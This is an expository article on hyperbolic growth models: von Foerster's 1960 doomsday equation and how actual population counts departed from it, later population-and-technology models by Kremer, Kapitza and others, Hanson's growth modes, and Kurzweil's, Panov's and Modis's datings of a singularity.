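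Von Foerster and his colleagues do seem to be serious about one claim in the paper. They argued that people had always developed enough technology to feed themselves, through several technological revolutions, and concluded "with considerable confidence" that this would hold for at least three more generations. They directed the argument against pessimists who expected famine, writing that "our great-great-grandchildren will not starve to death" but "will be squeezed to death."

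### The letters of 1961 and the reply of 1962

*Doomsday* (1961), the exchange in *Science* that opens with Robertson, Bond and colleagues, runs to eleven pages, compared with five for the original paper in the same journal. It includes letters from Hutton, Howland and Shinbrot and a reply by the original authors. Ámbito's *Una ecuación matemática anticipó el fin del mundo para noviembre de 2026* (2026) reports that mathematicians and demographers called the work ridiculous and manifestly absurd, and that the authors defended their calculations. In June 1961 the authors had a second exchange, with the demographer Ansley Coale, on population density and growth.

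*Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (Newkey-Burden, 2026) recounts the objection that births cannot speed up without limit because a pregnancy takes nine months. This is correct, but the limit matters only in the equation's last few years. Suppose that a quarter of the population gave birth every year and nobody died. The population could then grow by 25% a year, a rate the equation does not exceed until the end of 2022, when it gives a population of about 46 billion. The objection therefore rules out an infinite population but does not affect the forecasts for the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s.

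A deeper disagreement was about method. Demographers built their figures up from births and deaths, while the natural scientists extrapolated the total and believed that people's ability to communicate would keep enlarging their resources. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists the natural scientists' last contribution to the dispute, *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies* (April 1962). Demographers use "projection" for a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions, and "forecast" for a claim that the assumptions will hold. By this definition, the subtitle of the 1960 paper is a projection, because population approaches infinity only on the condition that it grows as it has for two millennia, but the passage about three more generations is a forecast.

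### The equation against the count

The first follow-ups favoured the equation. The mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* in July 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Umpleby titled his 1987 letter to the journal *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The table uses the equation's printed constants to show what "ahead" meant. The recorded count passes 3 billion in 1960, 4 billion in 1974, 5 billion in 1987 and 7 billion in 2011 (Quaker Earthcare Witness, 2021), and 6 billion in 1999 (Parabola, 2024). The figures for 1990 and 2024 are United Nations estimates, the first reported in *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* (Cohen, 1992) and the second by IBTimes UK. The counts for 1975, 2000 and 2020 are interpolations between these points. The last column gives a simple alternative, in which a population of 3 billion in 1960 grows forever at 1.49% a year, the rate the equation gives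 for that year.

| Middle of year | Equation (billions) | Recorded count (billions) | Count relative to equation | Constant 1.49% growth (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.0 | 7% above | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.1 | 13% above | 3.8 |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.3 | 4% above | 4.7 |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.1 | 13% below | 5.4 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.8 | 73% below | 7.3 |
| 2024 | 76.2 | 8.2 | 89% below | 7.8 |

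The equation's forecast first exceeded the actual population in about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the population still above the forecast at the halfway point, which he puts in 1994, but the gap by then was small enough for slightly different figures to reverse the order. The population was 0.9 billion below the forecast in 2000 and about 21 billion below it by 2020.

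The historian Alan MacEachern credits the equation with beating most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). It may well have done so, but it was not very accurate. If the world reached 4 billion in 1974, the equation was about 11% too low for that year. Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, puts the world only just past 4 billion in September 1976, which would reduce the error to 7%. The rival forecast was closer in 1975 and again from 2000 onwards.

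A better test is whether the growth rate kept rising. The same milestones give the following yearly averages.

| Period | Recorded growth | Growth in the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1974 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1974–1987 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1987–1999 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 1999–2011 | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| 2011–2024 | 1.2% | 14% |

Growth was faster than the equation predicted in the first period and slower in every later one. IBTimes UK puts the peak growth rate at about 2.3% in 1963, three years after the paper appeared. The population stayed above the equation's curve for another thirty years because it had started 7% above it and the gap widened in the 1960s. When the population reached 5 billion in July 1987, it was still 6% above the curve, about half the gap of 1974. *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987) already described growth as slowing. In 1987 the model still looked accurate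 if judged by population level alone, although the growth rate, which it predicted would keep rising, had been falling for more than two decades.

Fowler (1983) still held in *Binary Population Growth Processes* that population grew at a rate proportional to the square of its size. Under that law, annual growth should have risen from 2.1% in 1960–1974 to roughly 2.6% in 1974–1987, but it fell to 1.7%.

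### The demographic transition

The reversal is a result of the demographic transition, in which a society passes from high birth and death rates to low ones. Death rates fall first, as medicine, sanitation and food supplies improve. Birth rates stay high for a time, and the widening gap makes the population grow faster. Then birth rates fall too, the gap narrows and growth slows.

Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) attributes the acceleration in population growth to more children surviving, not to families having more children. Once parents could expect their children to live, they had fewer. Contraception and the move to cities contributed to this decline, and IBTimes UK also cites women's education and employment.

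In the paper's first equation, growth is births minus deaths. Deaths cannot fall below zero, so the growth rate could not keep rising unless the birth rate also rose. If births ran at 3.5% of the population a year, growth could not exceed 3.5% even if nobody died, and the fitted curve passes that rate in 1998. Staying on the curve after that would have required the birth rate to rise every year. The curve was fitted only to population totals, which change in the same way whether deaths fall or births rise, although only a fall in deaths has a natural limit.

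World population kept rising after its growth rate began to fall. In 1994, Moffett found surprising reductions in birth rates in many countries, yet the population was still growing by more than 90 million people a year. The population was young, so there were many new parents even as families got smaller. This momentum helped keep the population close to the equation's curve after the mechanism behind the fit had weakened.

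Demographers now expect the increase to stop. A 1997 study by Wolfgang Lutz, described in Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997), concluded that world population would probably never double again, though it allowed for a rise from 5.8 to 10.6 billion over eighty years. According to IBTimes UK, the UN projected in 2024 that the total would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and decline slightly by 2100. These are projections too, and they depend on assumptions about how many children people will have decades from now.

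### Friday, 13 November 2026

The date attracted a good deal of coverage, nearly all of it amused. In October, *Science* looked back at its own paper in a report, which Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) relayed. On the day, NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026) compared the UN's figure of 8.2 billion people with the 131 billion that the formula gives for 2025. The formula does give 131 billion for the middle of that year.

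Reports by Origo and UA.News misdescribed the model as assuming exponential growth. Under exponential growth, the population stays finite at every date, so the model would not have predicted a doomsday.

Ámbito reported that the equation had appeared in ecology and demography textbooks, in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963, and in an abortion case at the United States Supreme Court in 1971. People had used it in public argument well before anyone could say whether it worked.

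Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* quotes two researchers on the equation. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev considers its fit to population data from 1600 to about the mid-twentieth century extraordinary. The economist Javier Birchenall agrees, and thinks the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law.

### Date, equation and mechanism

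Population counts ruled out the forecast long ago, although its error range, read strictly, extends to 2032. Even with doomsday in 2032 and each constant set to the value within its stated range that produces the fewest people, the equation requires 21 billion people in 2024, when the actual population was 8.2 billion.

The equation has failed as a law of population growth, and this was clear from growth rates by the 1980s. It could still serve as a description of the years from 1600 to 1950, which is respectable for an equation with three constants. But that claim is much smaller than the paper's, and it could be made only after someone had seen the growth rate start to fall. A defender could also point to the word "if" in the subtitle and say that the condition stopped holding, but that leaves the equation with almost no predictive content.

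The paper's forecast about food was more accurate than its population curve. At its rate of about a hundred generations in two thousand years, three generations after 1960 end around 2020. Population had by then multiplied by 2.6, and growth had slowed because families became smaller, not because of mass starvation. NDTV reports that the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is roughly the cut the proposed "peoplo-stat" was meant to achieve. The growth rate peaked only three years after publication, so the paper can hardly have caused the slowdown, whether or not forecasts of this kind can prevent their own fulfillment.

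The coalition mechanism is harder to judge because it joins two steps. More people in contact with one another produce better technology, and better technology makes the population grow faster. The second step failed in the demographic transition, when people in richer and healthier societies chose to have fewer children, but this is only weak evidence about the first. Michael Kremer later kept the first step in his economic explanation of hyperbolic growth, while Sergey Kapitza altered the equation so that growth slows and the population stays finite. Von Foerster and his colleagues measured only population, not technology or communication, so neither the equation's good fit before 1960 nor its poor fit afterwards shows whether larger populations produce ideas faster.

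## Growth models in which people and ideas multiply each other, 1975 to 2006

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population but explained it only with a loose argument about coalitions. Later researchers looked for a firmer mechanism, and most found it in technology. People invent things, and inventions let more people live. According to Sandberg, Meyer and Vallée argued in 1975 that technology itself had grown faster than exponentially in fields from power to typesetting, probably along a hyperbola made up of many smaller logistic curves. They did not think infinite growth was feasible, and expected the hyperbola to end through "soft regulation" or in a catastrophe.

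### Kremer's derivation

The best-known version of the mechanism comes from an economist. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts with a world that has N people, a level of technology A and a fixed amount of land. Its output is

Y = AN^α

where α lies between 0 and 1, so each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is Y/N = AN^(α−1).

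Kremer then adopts Malthus's assumption that population rises when income is above some subsistence level ȳ and falls when it is below. If population adjusts quickly, income never strays far from ȳ. Setting AN^(α−1) equal to ȳ and solving for N gives

N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Better technology therefore produces more people, not richer ones. In percentage terms, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology:

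N'/N = (1/(1−α)) · A'/A

With α = ⅔, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

The other half of the model concerns where technology comes from. An invention costs the same to make however many people end up using it, a property that economists call nonrivalry. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something whatever the size of the population, and that a new idea improves technology by a certain percentage. N people then raise technology at the rate A'/A = gN, where g is research productivity per person. Substituting this into the previous equation gives

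N' = (g/(1−α)) N²

This is the growth equation with p = 2, so population becomes infinite in finite time. Sandberg writes the output equation slightly differently and gets a different constant in front of N², but the exponent is still 2.

The Malthusian half of the model is fairly plausible for most of history. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* estimates that the Earth could support no more than 10 million people by foraging, and in Kremer's figures the population was 4 or 5 million between 10,000 and 5000 BC. The research half applies to the whole world, not to single countries, because ideas cross borders. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire and was much richer, but Belgians could use inventions from everywhere.

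### The population record and the rising seas

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Across 37 periods, the yearly growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. That share fell to 62% when he gave longer periods more weight. When he estimated the exponent p from the data instead of fixing it, he got values between 1.9 and 2.4, though he warned that the data constrained it only weakly.

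If the growth rate rises by 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people, a population that was 5.3 billion in 1990 becomes infinite about 36 years later, in 2026. Kremer had fitted the same type of curve to much the same historical data, so this result hardly confirms the doomsday equation.

Population and its growth rate both rose steeply in the last few centuries, so a good overall fit might reflect little more than that rise. Kremer therefore looked for evidence from societies that could not have learned from one another. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If all five began with similar technology and population density, the largest had the most inventors and should have advanced fastest.

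By 1500 the regions ranked in technology as predicted. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then mainland Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers. Tasmania came fourth. Its people lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Flinders Island came last, its people having died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer puts the probability of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders.

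Those odds assume that every order was equally likely. Larger regions may also have had a wider range of climates, crops and animals, which would produce the same ranking. The loss of bone tools does suggest that a small population can lose knowledge it already has, which the simple equation leaves out.

The exact densities fit much less well than the ranking. Kremer chose g/(1−α) to match the Old World and then calculated the other three.

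| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The figure for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. The fit also needs a feedback constant about six times the one from the population record. With feedback that strong, the Old World's population of 407 million in 1500 would have become infinite by about 1573. Kremer acknowledges the higher constant and suggests several causes, including an underestimate of the population in 10,000 BC. The regional data are decent evidence that more people produce more technology, but they provide little evidence about whether the exponent is 2.

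### Getting rid of the infinity

Population adjusts instantly in Kremer's simple model, but only at a limited speed in his fuller version. As technological progress accelerates, births fall behind and income per person begins to rise. Higher income at first makes population grow faster, but above a certain income people have fewer children, so growth slows and population never reaches infinity. The same inventions that caused the acceleration therefore also lead to this demographic transition. But Kremer assumed that fertility falls at high incomes because existing evidence already showed it, and he did not estimate the income at which the fall begins. The fuller model is therefore consistent with the slowdown of the 1960s but could not have predicted when it would happen.

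The anthropologist Andrey Korotayev, whose model dates from 2006 and 2007, also allows population to lag behind technology, but leaves income out. His equations, as Sandberg gives them, are

N' = a(bT − N)N

T' = cNT

where T is technology, bT is the largest population it can feed, and a, b and c are constants. The population equation is a logistic curve whose ceiling rises with technology, and the technology equation is the same as Kremer's. To see where they lead, suppose that population stays at a constant fraction of the ceiling. Then N and T grow at the same percentage rate, cN, and so N' = cN². The population equation agrees if the fraction is a/(a + c), and a population that starts at any other fraction moves towards this one. People and technology then reach infinity on the same date. Nothing in the two equations makes growth slow as people become richer, so they cannot by themselves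 describe the decades after 1970, although Francis Heylighen later argued that a change in how people reproduce could reconcile the two.

Rein Taagepera, a political scientist, had already published a model in 1979 that included resources. With M for the largest population that technology and resources can support, it becomes

N' = k[1 − e^(−aT^n)][1 − N/M]N, where M = fT^q R/(R + C)

T' = h[N/(U + N)]^m T

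R is the remaining stock of nonrenewable resources, and the other letters are constants. Better technology raises the ceiling M, but M falls once R has shrunk to about the size of C. Technology grows faster as population rises while N is far below U, but grows at the constant rate h when N is far above U.

Taagepera's model gives hyperbolic growth while population is small, technology primitive and resources plentiful. If resources run short first, population levels off and probably declines. If people learn to recycle first, hyperbolic growth continues until something else interrupts it. If population becomes large while resources last, Sandberg describes its growth as doubly exponential. This phase must be temporary, because the expressions in square brackets cannot exceed 1, so population never grows faster than the rate k and its long-run growth can be at most exponential.

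The physicist Sergey Kapitza did without technology and resources. Kapitza (1992), in *A mathematical model for global population growth*, treats growth as largely independent of outside conditions, and Kapitza (1996), in *The phenomenological theory of world population growth*, makes it proportional to the square of the population. On the resulting hyperbola, N = C/(t_c − t), the number of people added each year is C/(t_c − t)², which has no limit. But people take decades to grow up and have children. Kapitza therefore brought in a characteristic time τ, on the scale of a human life, and the yearly increase becomes

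dN/dt = C/((t_c − t)² + τ²)

Centuries before t_c, τ makes almost no difference and the curve is a hyperbola. The yearly increase peaks near t_c at C/τ², then falls symmetrically. Adding up the increases over all time gives a final population of πC/τ. With C at about 180 billion, as in the 1960 fit, and a τ of 40 years, this comes to 14 billion. In 1996 Kapitza expected population to settle at that level; his 1992 figure was 15 billion.

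A limit on reproduction keeps the population from becoming infinite but does not explain why it levels off. If population could grow by at most 4% a year, and nothing else changed, it would keep growing at that rate. The plateau comes from a separate assumption, that Kapitza's equation is symmetric around t_c. So far the symmetry has fit the data reasonably well. A 2006 version, which Sandberg cites, places the turning point in 2000, and the milestones of 5, 6 and 7 billion people came twelve years apart. But most of that growth had already happened by 2006, and ceilings of 14 or 15 billion look too high beside the United Nations' projected peak of 10.3 billion.

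### Can an equation for knowledge be allowed to reach infinity?

Growth theorists met the same problem in their equations for knowledge. The usual form is

X' = gX^φ

which is the growth equation with knowledge as X and φ in place of p. With a constant number of researchers, a singularity therefore needs φ above 1.

Kremer's model does not need so strong an effect, because new ideas also increase the population. Suppose each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, regardless of how much people already know, so that φ = 0 and A' = gN. With α = ⅔, population still follows the growth equation with p = 5/3, and still becomes infinite. Kremer also considers the general form A' = gN^ψA^φ, which the economist Charles Jones had proposed. He uses modern growth rates and the long population record to estimate φ = ⅖ and ψ = 6/5, which give p = 2.

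He rules out φ above 1 on empirical grounds, so different data could overturn his conclusion. If φ were above 1, growth in technology would have accelerated ever more sharply. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, but it certainly did not rise by another 1.5 points in the twentieth.

Hakenes and Irmen (2005), in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, rule it out on principle. Following the economist Robert Solow, they hold that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. They add a condition about the past: knowledge should shrink towards zero as one goes back in time, but should never reach zero on a finite date. When φ is above 1, the equation fails the condition about the future. When φ is below 1, it fails the condition about the past, because knowledge springs from nothing at

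t = −X₀^(1−φ)/((1−φ)g)

Only φ = 1, exponential growth, passes both tests, and an exponent has no particular reason to equal exactly 1.

Adding population to the model does not help much, because if population grows exponentially and φ = 1, knowledge stays above zero in the infinite past even as population approaches zero. Hakenes and Irmen also examine Kremer's pair of equations and conclude that knowledge stays finite at every date if φ is at most 1. Their proof treats population as finite at every date. This holds if the birth rate has a maximum, but Hakenes and Irmen let population growth rise without limit as income rises, so population and knowledge can still become infinite at the same finite date.

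Sandberg replies that a model this abstract needs to hold only over a limited range, not for all time. The condition about the past shows that he is right. If knowledge now grows at 2% a year and φ is ½, the equation implies that people knew nothing a century ago. That is absurd, but it is no reason to reject the equation as a guide to the next ten years. But a model that holds only over a limited range cannot support a forecast of a singularity unless something outside the equation shows that the range extends nearly to the singularity.

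Capital accumulation can also take the place of population growth. In an extension that Sandberg describes, researchers use equipment as well as labour, and savings turn part of output into more equipment. With a fixed population, growth can still reach infinity if the exponents on knowledge and capital in the research equation add up to more than 1, even if neither exceeds 1 alone.

### Hanson's sequence of exponential modes

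All these models describe a single process that speeds up. Robin Hanson instead proposed that history was a series of exponential growth phases, each with a constant growth rate far higher than the one before. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* credits him as the first to study economic output, not just population, over such a long period.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, uses 54 estimates of world product going back to two million BC. Most come from the economic historian Brad De Long, who worked out early output from population, on the reasoning that income per person had long been roughly constant. Hanson chose the constants that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output. To join two exponentials x and y, he used the formula

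(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a = 1, this is their sum. A larger a makes the change from one growth rate to the next more abrupt, and a value near zero makes it more gradual. The best fit with three exponentials was as follows.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part | Growth of output during the mode | Value of a at its start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 480-fold | – |
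| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | over 590-fold so far | 0.094 |

Hanson's model of three exponentials and two joins had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. The comparison favors the exponential model because it has eight constants, while a hyperbola has only two or three, and Hanson does not adjust for the difference.

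The world economy has never doubled in as little as 6.3 years. It was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, which he interpreted as the middle of a long, slow transition to faster growth. His constants imply that output should have been growing by about 5.5% a year in 2020, on its way to 11%. World growth this century has been closer to 3 or 4%, so this part of the fit has done badly.

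Hanson ran his own test by refitting the model to data up to 1900. The three-mode version predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but it grew 37-fold. A plain sum of four exponentials, which he liked less, predicted 35-fold growth. Both predictions are respectable for a century-long forecast, but Hanson had chosen the two formulas after seeing the whole record.

He explained the jumps by suggesting that a new way of growing becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. If so, another jump could follow. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If growth sped up by a similar factor from a doubling time of 6.3 years, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks.

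The predicted start of the next growth mode depends on how doublings are counted. If industry multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming had, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Hanson then counted each mode's doublings only while that mode was dominant, which moved the dates to 2067 and 2075. He also tried a comparison with the evolution of animal brains, whose maximum size had doubled about every 34 million years, and got 2072 or 2120 depending on the method. None of these dates deserves much confidence, because they are based on only two or three past cases.

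Hanson's forecasts also changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he expected a doubling time between one month and four years, perhaps within 50 years. In a later abstract, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century. That is appropriately cautious, but the window is so long that people alive today have little chance of seeing the forecast fail.

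### Telling the modes from a hyperbola

Both accounts can fit the same history because Hanson's jumps nearly follow a hyperbola. Output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting mode, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times in the change to farming. Output doubled 7.6 times during farming, and the growth rate then doubled 7.2 times in the change to industry. Across these modes, the growth rate rises almost in proportion to output, as Kremer found for population. If such jumps continued forever, each mode would be much shorter than the last, and output would still become infinite in finite time. Hanson considers an endless series unreasonable.

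The useful data therefore lie within a single mode. A commentator on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* writes the growth rate as sY^B, where B = p − 1. Hanson's account requires B to be close to 0 throughout the farming era and much higher during the transitions, whereas a hyperbola requires the same positive B throughout.

Kremer's population figures allow a rough check, since income per person changed little before 1600 and so population can stand in for output. The hyperbola in this table uses his slope of 0.52 percentage points per billion people.

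| Period | Population, millions | Recorded yearly growth | Hyperbola, start to end of period | Hanson's farming mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BC – AD 1 | 7 to 170 | 0.080% | 0.004% to 0.09% | 0.076% |
| AD 1 – 1600 | 170 to 545 | 0.073% | 0.09% to 0.29% | 0.076% |
| 1600 – 1900 | 545 to 1,625 | 0.36% | 0.29% to 0.85% | changing to industry |

For 5,600 years population grew at a nearly constant average rate while its size increased almost eightyfold. This favours Hanson, but less than it seems to, because De Long's output series draws on the same population estimates, which partly explains the match with 0.076%. Kremer noticed that growth before 200 BC was above his line, and suggested that this was because people had been settling new land. He also tested for a break at the industrial revolution and found one around 1800 when he left out the figures after 1960, but not in the full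 record.

Better evidence would have to come from sources other than these population estimates, such as dated settlements or tools. Hanson proposes one such test in *Testing My Growth Model*, where he expects growth to have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was nearly at full speed 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites finds that support a gradual change, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had thought. A hyperbola also implies gradual change, so these finds do not distinguish his model from a hyperbolic one. They are also hard to reconcile with his own fit, in which the change from hunting to farming is abrupt, taking centuries rather than tens of thousands of years.

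Future growth would distinguish the two models more clearly. If growth is hyperbolic, the growth rate should roughly double each time world output doubles, with no long pauses. If Hanson is right, the growth rate should level off at a doubling time of about six years and then, within a few years, become more than a hundred times faster. The new mode should also be visible early, as a small part of the economy growing at its own rate long before it affected the total. Computer hardware, the example Hanson mentions, was doubling every one to two years, much faster than the economy but at least twenty times too slow for a mode that doubles in two weeks.

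## Dating the singularity from historical milestones, since 1999

Kremer and Hanson fitted curves to quantities such as population and economic output. Other writers list the major turning points of history, from the first cells to the internet, measure the gap between each event and the next, and extrapolate to the date at which the gaps reach zero. Korotayev, whose population model reaches infinity in a similar way, traces the earliest such calculation from human history to Henry Adams. He reports in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) that Adams arrived at two dates in 1909, 1921 and 2025.

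### How shrinking gaps produce a date

Suppose a historian lists six events, in the years 0, 800, 1200, 1400, 1500 and 1550. The gaps are 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years, each half the one before. If the halving continues, the next gaps are 25 years, 12.5, 6.25 and so on, which add up to 50 years, so infinitely many events occur before 1600. In general, if each gap is the previous one divided by α, where α > 1, the dates approach a limit g/(α − 1) years after the last event listed, where g is the last gap in years.

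In the same list, the gap after each event is half the time left until 1600, so the rate of events (one divided by the gap) is 2/(1600 − t). This rate is a hyperbola and obeys the growth equation with p = 2.

Suppose the historian drops one event as not important enough. The historian can then recalculate the limit in at least two reasonable ways. One uses the average ratio between successive gaps. The other plots each gap against its starting date, fits a straight line to the points, and finds the date at which the line reaches zero.

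| Events listed | Gaps in years | Limit from the average ratio | Limit from the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 800, 400, 200, 100, 50 | 1600 | 1600 |
| Without 1500 | 800, 400, 200, 150 | 1751 | 1664 |
| Without 800 | 1200, 200, 100, 50 | 1577 | 1520 |

The methods give exactly the same date when applied to the full list. Dropping a single event moves the date by 23 to 151 years. In one case, the calculated date of the singularity is 1520, which is before the last event on the list.

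### Kurzweil's law and its equations

Kurzweil proposed his law of accelerating returns in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) explains that an evolutionary process uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. In his account, each technology follows an S-shaped curve, and when its growth levels off, a new "paradigm" takes over and continues the overall growth. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth paradigm in computing and expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but computing to keep growing.

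He also claimed that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. This figure seems to come from applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years.

Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, expected twenty years of progress, at the 2000 rate, in the next fourteen years and the same amount again in the seven after that. The historian Michael Bess continues this schedule with "and so on" and finds that it soon becomes absurd (Bess, in *Appendix L*). If the intervals kept halving, the schedule would indeed reach a limit in 2028. If the rate of progress instead doubles every decade, successive portions of twenty years' progress take about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years.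 These intervals shrink more and more slowly, and their sum has no limit.

The equations are in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book. Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

which together give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, an ordinary exponential. He then adds the resources that people devote to computing, N = c₃e^(c₄t), which also grow exponentially. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V:

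dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

Dividing by W and integrating gives

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, so W is finite at every date. The 2001 essay starts from the same assumptions but derives the wrong formula from them. That formula has the form (C^(at))^(bt), which equals C^(abt²), so its percentage growth rate rises linearly, not exponentially.

The appendix lists equations that reach infinity, including dW/dt = W^a with a above 1. Kurzweil rejects them, as he had in his exchange with Moravec and Vinge, because matter and energy appear to be finite. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) therefore accepts that mathematically "the growth rates will still be finite".

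### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil needed a threshold because an equation without an asymptote does not determine a date for the singularity. In the question-and-answer essay, he sets the date at 2045, when he expects newly built machines to have a billion times the combined intelligence of everyone alive in 2005.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the book's arithmetic. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, and by the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy the same capacity. The world will spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines will have a billion times humanity's capacity.

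The appendix also contains a formula, fitted to twentieth-century machines, for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

Combining this with spending of a trillion dollars a year gives a date for any threshold.

| New machine capacity in one year, relative to all human brains | Year |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 2034 |
| A million times | 2042 |
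| A billion times | 2049 |

By this formula the billionfold threshold falls in 2049, so 2045 requires either higher spending or loose rounding. The choice of threshold matters much more. The book's main text has hardware matching all human brains in the early 2030s, and AI Impacts finds it unclear why that would not already be a profound disruption. The billionfold threshold might give a latest date by which something dramatic should have happened, but it does not identify a particular event. The calculation also covers only hardware, although Kurzweil agrees that software is equally necessary.

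Kurzweil's threshold for the singularity has since changed, though his date is still 2045. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* describes the billionfold gain as an increase in people's own effective intelligence after they merge with machines. Penguin's description of a later Kurzweil book gives the same date but a millionfold gain.

The formula for computing power is much easier to test than the singularity. It implies a doubling time of 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2025. The NZ Herald describes Kurzweil still arguing for the date from a chart of computing power per dollar over 85 years that shows growth as a steady diagonal line. If the chart has a logarithmic scale, as such charts normally do, a straight line means a constant doubling time, whereas a double exponential would curve upwards.

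### The same kind of data as a hyperbola

Kurzweil's book also contains charts titled "Countdown to Singularity", which plot the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the first of the two occurred. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil takes this as more evidence of exponential progress. Korotayev points out that the straight line indicates hyperbolic growth, because exponential growth would appear as a curve on these axes. The charts therefore imply an infinity that Kurzweil's equations exclude.

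One of the charts uses a list by the forecaster Theodore Modis. Its 27 events, in the version Kurzweil used, run from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Korotayev turned each gap into a rate, y, and looked for the critical time that gave the best power-law fit. He found

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

with an R² of 0.9989, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The fitted power of the time remaining was 1.003, which he rounded to 1.

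The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled a separate list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. He and Modis did not know of each other's work, and their original lists had no source in common. Yet Korotayev's fit to Panov's list gives nearly the same curve, with a constant of 1.886, a critical time of 2027 and an R² of 0.9991.

Panov's own calculation had put the limit in 2004. He treated the gaps as a geometric series and found that each was on average 2.67 times shorter than the one before. He later studied the slowing of scientific and technological growth. Korotayev does not expect infinite progress in 2027 or 2029. He interprets the calculated date as a sign of an inflexion point, and argues that the slowdown began decades before that date, as it did for world population. He also attributes much of the agreement with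 the doomsday equation's 2026.87 to coincidence.

### Modis's logistic curve and his dispute with Kurzweil

Modis reached the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil's before Kurzweil's book appeared. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) used thirteen sets of milestones and assumed that all the milestones were equally important, so a shorter gap between them meant a faster rise in complexity. Modis compared an exponential with a logistic curve and chose the logistic, partly for its fit and partly on grounds of "common sense". The logistic curve implied that complexity was already growing as fast as it ever would. Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* places the peak growth rate in his model around 1990, and Korotayev places it around 2000.

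According to *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, Modis plotted complexity against each milestone's position in the sequence rather than its date. An exponential on that scale means the gaps between milestones shrink by a constant factor, as in the invented example, so the sequence reaches a limit in finite time. The first half of a logistic curve looks much like an exponential, and only the last few events can distinguish them.

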